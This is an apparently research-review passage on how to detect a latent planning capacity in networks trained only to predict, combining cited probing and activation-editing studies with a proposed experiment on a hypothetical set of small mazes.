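A network trained with reward can learn to plan without being given a model of its world. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. To conclude that the agent plans, they required evidence that it forms plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on them. Using probes, they could read from the network's activity which way the agent would later push a box from each square. In their examples, the agent extended its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and it dropped a route that looked promising but turned out to be blocked. The researchers could also steer the agent's behaviour by changing the plans inside the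 network.

The evidence from a more lifelike setting is weaker. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to survive in a large simulated landscape, rewarding them for staying healthy, fed, watered and rested. The agents first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. A simple decoder could estimate their position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance. But the researchers had also trained these agents to report their current position, and without that training the decoder did no better than chance. Regular routes could make future positions predictable even if the agents never compared alternatives, and the researchers did not test whether altering the position code changed the agents' course.

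The Sokoban agent shows that a network can learn something close to search without a brain-like division into parts. Similarly, Jensen's recurrent networks learned to hold and revise whole routes when trained on the best actions. But neither study tested a network trained only to predict. Researchers could do this by training the Sokoban network only to predict recorded games and then looking for the same plans.

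## How could planning capacity be detected before it shows in behaviour?

A network with a latent capacity to plan can behave just like a network without one. To detect the capacity early, researchers can read the network's internal activity, change that activity, change the task, or train the network a little further and see how quickly it learns. Each method can mislead on its own, but together they can distinguish a stored map from a search that uses it in an environment small enough to know completely.

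### A town of small mazes

A hypothetical set of 1,000 small mazes shares one layout, but each maze has different place names. From the start, S, a walker goes to A1 or B1. From A1, walkers go to R one time in 20 and otherwise to A2, which leads to P. B1 leads to B2 and then to B3, where walkers go to P, Q or R equally often. Every walk ends at P, Q or R.

A transformer is trained only to predict the next place in logs of walks through 1,000 mazes. In 800 of them, half the logs open with the name of a destination, and those walkers take the shortest route there. Some logs from these mazes also open with a notice that a path has closed. In the other 200, the test mazes, the logs name no destinations, no paths close, and every walker wanders by habit. By the end of training, the network should have learned what a destination name means, but its logs from the test mazes contain only wandering.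 This makes its situation there similar to that of Tolman's rats that explored a maze without a food reward.

### Reading the map

A probe takes the network's activity at one place, together with the network's vector for another place, and estimates whether the second can follow the first. Researchers train it on the 800 mazes and test it on the other 200. The network could store several kinds of knowledge that would help the probe. From A1, they differ as follows:

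| Place | One move away? | Shortest distance | SR, γ = 0.5 | SR, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | yes | 1 | 0.475 | 0.855 |
| R | yes | 1 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| P | no | 2 | 0.238 | 0.770 |
| Q | no | out of reach | 0 | 0 |

The probe's results for P show whether the network stores anything beyond single links. Its results for R show whether the map records distances or is a successor representation (SR), because R is closer than P, but its entry in an SR with γ = 0.9 is 17 times smaller than P's. The last layers are a poor place to look for this difference because they prepare the next prediction, and R is an unlikely next place whichever map the network has. The probe should be simple, since a powerful one could compute an SR from stored links, or the links from a stored SR.

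A probe can also score well on an untrained network. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on tasks such as sorting and multiplication, and used probes to look for the answers in their activity. Just before a network with 85 million parameters learned to reverse five digits, it got no answers right, while a probe identified 77% of the correct tokens. But when the task was to compare two numbers, probes did well even on networks with random weights, because the input still passes through such a network and a probe can learn to use it to choose among a few possible answers. The same probe should therefore be run on an untrained copy of the network.

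Shuffled labels provide another check. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) trains probes of increasing size on robot-control models, once with the true labels and once with shuffled ones, and tests whether extra size helps more with the true labels. In the town, shuffling would keep the number of reachable places the same but change which places they are.

Neither control rules out that the answer is easy to work out from the text. *Before the Choice* ran into this problem with Gemma-4-31B, which chose between two routes in graphs described in the prompt. The study tried to use a probe to read a place on the route the model did not choose. It dropped its original target because, in all 300 pilot graphs, that place was the one with the lowest reward printed in the prompt. With a better target, the probe was right about both graphs in 2.0% of 293 matched pairs, compared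 with 19.5% for a baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice.

A later version kept the model's choice and the information about each candidate the same within a pair, and changed only which candidate was correct. A method that relied on that information alone could be right at most half the time. The probe scored 52.1%, which was not significantly better than chance. Researchers could build similar pairs in the town by connecting the side lane to R with B1 instead of A1, without changing anything else.

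### How far ahead, and how many routes?

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided training a probe on the answers. They compressed a network's activity on the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, did the same for its activity at each later step, and counted which codes occurred together. From these counts they calculated the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another:

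$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

It is zero if the codes are unrelated. Its absolute size depends on how the researchers compress the activity, so they compared values only within an experiment.

One study trained small transformers on two kinds of task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, activity on the prompt held information mainly about the next few tokens, and this information fell to about a fifth by ten tokens ahead. On path-finding problems, it did not fade like this. For paths with two intermediate points, the prompt activity held more information about the second point than the first, as one would expect from a network that works backwards from the goal. How far ahead a network prepares therefore depends on what the task requires, so a test on ordinary sentences could miss an ability that shows up on path-finding problems.

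Each path-finding problem also had two correct paths and a decoy. For problems that the network solved, the researchers compared the information about the correct path it had not used with the information about the decoy:

| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: solved | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

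A ratio above 1 means the network kept more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. This is some of the best evidence that pure predictors represent a route they do not take, as they would have to if they search. But a network that traced links back from the goal would find both correct paths without comparing them. The measure is an average over many problems, so it can't show what the network represented in any one of them. The researchers also did not change the network's activity to see whether the unused path affected the choice.

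### Moving the network's position or goal

In the town, researchers could replace the network's internal pattern for one place with that for another. A network at A1 that receives the pattern for B1 should next go to B2. A network at S that is heading for P should turn towards B1 if its goal pattern is changed to Q. To test whether the network searches, researchers would have to edit its pattern for the end of a route. For example, a network at S might be heading for Q while its activity represents P as the place beyond A2. If researchers replace that pattern for P with the pattern for Q, a network that compares routes should switch its first turn from B1 to A1.

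Edits need controls too, because some will seem to work by luck. Bush and colleagues' edits steered their Sokoban agent onto a longer walking route in up to 98.8% of attempts, but edits of a similar size based on random probes also did so in about 30%. Edits meant to change a box's route worked in up to 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random edits in the same layer.

A failed edit is harder to interpret. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training. At the first stage, step 1,000, a probe could already read the relevant variable almost perfectly in every model. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, pushing the model's activity along the probe's direction affected the answer no more than pushing it in a random direction. In four of the other five, the push made the answer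 worse.

These tasks did not involve planning, but they show that a network can contain readable information long before a simple edit to that information has any effect. The network may not have been using the information, or may have been using it along a different direction from the one edited. In the taxi model trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues compared two ways of averaging activity to get a pattern for each intersection. The method that was better at reading the taxi's position (70% against 54%) was much worse at moving it (4.5% against 35.5%). Researchers should therefore try several kinds of edit before concluding that a network does not use information a probe can read.

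### Three changes to the maze

The revaluation tests ask for the network's first move from S in a test maze. The input names a goal and, in one test, includes a notice that the path from A2 to P has closed. As in the human experiments that *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes, the change lies further along the route. If walkers in that maze usually began by going to A1, the predictions are:

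| Test | Goal | Habit | SR with γ = 0.9 | Search for the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar route | P | A1 | A1 | A1 |
| Moved goal | Q | A1 | B1 | B1 |
| Closed path from A2 to P | P | A1 | A1 | B1 |
| Rarely taken lane | R | A1 | B1 | A1 |

When the path closes, the SR's entries for P are still 0.77 from A1 and 0.24 from B1, so a walker following them goes to the dead end. For R, search finds the lane from A1, which gets there in two moves. The SR's entries for R are only 0.045 from A1, because walkers rarely used the lane, and 0.24 from B1, so the SR favours the four-move route for any γ above about 0.39. Below that, it discounts the longer route so heavily that it favours A1, as search does.

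An SR therefore produces a distinct pattern of choices, which neither habit nor random guessing would produce. Habit and search give the same result for R, but they can easily be separated by having walkers usually begin by going to B1 in half the mazes. This reverses the habit column and leaves the other two columns unchanged.

The closed path is the most demanding test. A network with a stored table of shortest distances would find both Q and R, but the table wouldn't cover a closure in a maze where nothing had ever closed. The network might still have learned a crude rule from the other 800 mazes, such as avoiding the side named in a notice. Giving it the same notice with R as the goal would reveal such a rule, because the closure doesn't affect the lane and A1 is still the right choice.

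Planning is easier to isolate in networks than in people or rats. Researchers can freeze a network's weights so that it can't update its stored map between the change and the choice, and require an answer in the next token so that it can't reason in writing. Even then, a network that sometimes succeeds after a closure may not be searching. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes a successor representation that also tracks how its entries vary together. When one row changes, it adjusts related rows, and in simulations this gave partial success with changed transitions without any replay. A network could have learned to use the closure notice in a similar way.

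The rare lane also needs care, because results from people conflict. In the experiments that Carvalho and colleagues review, people handled a neglected path about as badly as changed transitions. In Musial's study, they handled it as well as a moved reward.

### How much training does the map save?

If the network fails these tests, it may have the map and lack only practice in using it. Researchers could fine-tune it on walks to named destinations in the test mazes and count how many it needs before it chooses correctly 90% of the time. They would do the same with a control network and calculate

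$$\text{savings}=1-\frac{N_{\text{network}}}{N_{\text{control}}}$$

If the network needs 200 walks and the control needs 2,000, the savings are 90%.

A good control is a network trained on the same logs, but with the place names in the 200 test mazes reshuffled for every walk. It sees each name just as often and gets the same practice in the other 800 mazes, but can't learn the layout of the test mazes. An untrained network would be an unfair control because it would also have to learn what a walk looks like and what a destination name means.

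Fine-tuning can also create the ability it was meant to reveal, so researchers should leave 100 of the test mazes out of the fine-tuning and test the network on those too. The control can only guess in these mazes. If the network does better, it must have learned their layout before fine-tuning, just as the transformer had memorised only single links before it learned to find routes.

The amount of fine-tuning also matters. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took language models from many stages of training and tested them on tasks where weaker models do no better than guessing and stronger ones suddenly improve. Fine-tuning made this improvement appear in weaker models, and using more examples made it appear in even weaker ones. A network's success on a test after fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report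 how many examples it took.

Snell and colleagues used this pattern to make forecasts. They measured a model's general ability by its *loss*, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The loss $E$ at which a task becomes possible after fine-tuning on $D$ examples roughly followed

$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

where $k$, α and $C$ are numbers fitted to the results. They fitted the curve using only models that still failed without fine-tuning, then extended it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. In some cases, this correctly predicted when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. The same could be done in the town. Researchers would find the earliest checkpoint that can head for named goals after 400, 200, 100 and 50 walks, and extrapolate to the checkpoint that would need none.

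### From one checkpoint to the next

Running all these tests throughout training would show which abilities come first. Beckmann and colleagues did part of this for the taxi world. They trained a smaller transformer on random walks through Manhattan for 300,000 steps and measured it at 12 checkpoints, including these:

| Training step | Legal moves exactly right | Error in goal direction | Intersections read reliably | Streets read correctly | Journeys without an illegal move | Success with detours |
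|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 77.7° | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 700 | 38.6% | 32.9° | 3.8% | 12.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 20.5% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 59.4% | 48.5% | 29.0% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 74.9% | 87.0% | 59.5% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 82.6% | 95.0% | 77.0% |

The network learned the legal moves and the direction to the goal before it could reliably tell intersections apart. By step 1,500, its internal pattern for an intersection usually gave exactly the right set of legal moves, and its representation of the goal's direction was nearly as good as it would ever be. But probes could read only a fifth of the streets, and almost every long journey contained an illegal move. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the network first groups intersections by their legal moves and only later separates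 the members of each group.

An observer with these measurements would have known at step 1,500 that the network was learning to navigate, when its journeys gave almost no sign of it. Some of that lead comes from how strict the behavioural test is. A network that makes a legal move 95% of the time will complete only about 5% of 60-move journeys without a mistake, so measuring the legality of each move would have shown progress earlier. The evidence for this lead also comes from a single training run, and the researchers chose which layers to measure by looking at the finished network.

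Some tests gave misleading results. At step 200, the network scored 0.40 on Vafa's compression test, not far below its final 0.48, although fewer than 2% of its journeys were legal. A network can pass that test by predicting the same wrong continuations for two routes to the same intersection. Another test inserts one intersection's pattern and checks which comes next. On this test, the share of streets with the right answer in the top five fell from 59% at step 30,000 to 32% at the end, while the probe for streets kept improving. This fits Beckmann and colleagues' suspicion that the test is unreliable for smaller models.

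Comparing models of different sizes can also reveal abilities before they work reliably, as with the partly formed planning features in mid-sized Qwen-3 models. But as models grow, information can become easier to read from them even if they don't use it, as with most of the rhymes that Ma and Rui could read at the line break.

### What the tests can miss

A linear probe can fail because the network stores the information in another form. Researchers first used a nonlinear probe to read the board from a network trained on Othello, and others later found a linear code for the same board. A failed probe should therefore come with a positive control, such as showing that the same kind of probe can read the network's current place. In *Before the Choice*, the original probe compared the model's activity with fixed vectors for the place names. Later checks showed that it could not reliably recover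 even some labels printed in the prompt, so its failure to find the unchosen route was weak evidence that the model did not represent that route.

Editing too few parts of a network can miss a plan that is spread across several. Ma and Rui found no measurable effect in Gemma-3-27B when they replaced the output of any single attention head at the line break, and almost none when they replaced the outputs of the three heads that attended most to the rhyming word. But replacing five redirected the rhyme in 46% of attempts.

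The wrong prompt can also hide an ability. In *Before the Choice*, Gemma was supposed to answer with a single letter, but it sometimes began with "To" instead. The study therefore compared the probabilities of the two permitted letters, which separates choosing badly from answering in the wrong format. In the town, researchers should likewise compare the probabilities of A1 and B1, and phrase the request in each way used in the network's training.

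*Before the Choice* also tested its probes only on a model that could already do the task, and rejected a smaller model that chose correctly only 56% of the time, close to guessing. This restriction makes a failed probe easier to interpret, but it excludes any model whose ability to plan does not yet show in its behaviour. For those models, the positive control has to be something else they can do, such as predicting the next place on an ordinary walk.

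### Has an internal measure forecast planning?

No study appears to have used an internal measure to predict when a network would begin to plan. Several have found internal changes that came before changes in behaviour or at the same time. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026), an internal signal passed a preset threshold while the network still answered only 2.5% of new two-step questions correctly. The signal came before the improvement in behaviour, but this was a single training run, and the questions did not require a choice between routes.

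Bush and colleagues studied planning more directly. They examined the Sokoban agent after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The better a probe could read the agent's plans at a checkpoint, the more extra levels the agent solved when it was made to wait five steps before moving. But the probe's accuracy and this benefit from waiting increased together, so the probe did not detect planning before it showed in behaviour. The agent also learned from reward, rather than from prediction alone.

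Billa tested whether an internal measure could serve as an early sign of new abilities in general. The measure estimates how many dimensions a network's activity effectively uses on a task. It drops sharply early in training and then recovers, and for hard tasks this always happened before the network learned the task. In Pythia-2.8B, this happened about 49,000 steps before the model began to solve puzzles about putting things in order.

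The drop is a weak predictor of later learning, though. It occurred on every task, easy or hard, and its depth did not predict which of the hard tasks a network would learn first. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model showed nearly the same drop on the ordering puzzles as the model that kept improving, but its accuracy never rose above 28% and later fell to 4%.

The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues produced real forecasts, but it measures behaviour after extra training, and they applied it to tasks such as school mathematics and general knowledge. To test an internal measure in the same way, researchers could train ten networks on the town and use them to choose the measure, the layer and the threshold. They would then predict the checkpoint at which each of ten new networks would first pass the closed-path test. Some of the new networks should train on data that rules out success,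 such as logs in which nobody ever goes from B3 to P, to check that the measure doesn't predict an ability that never develops.
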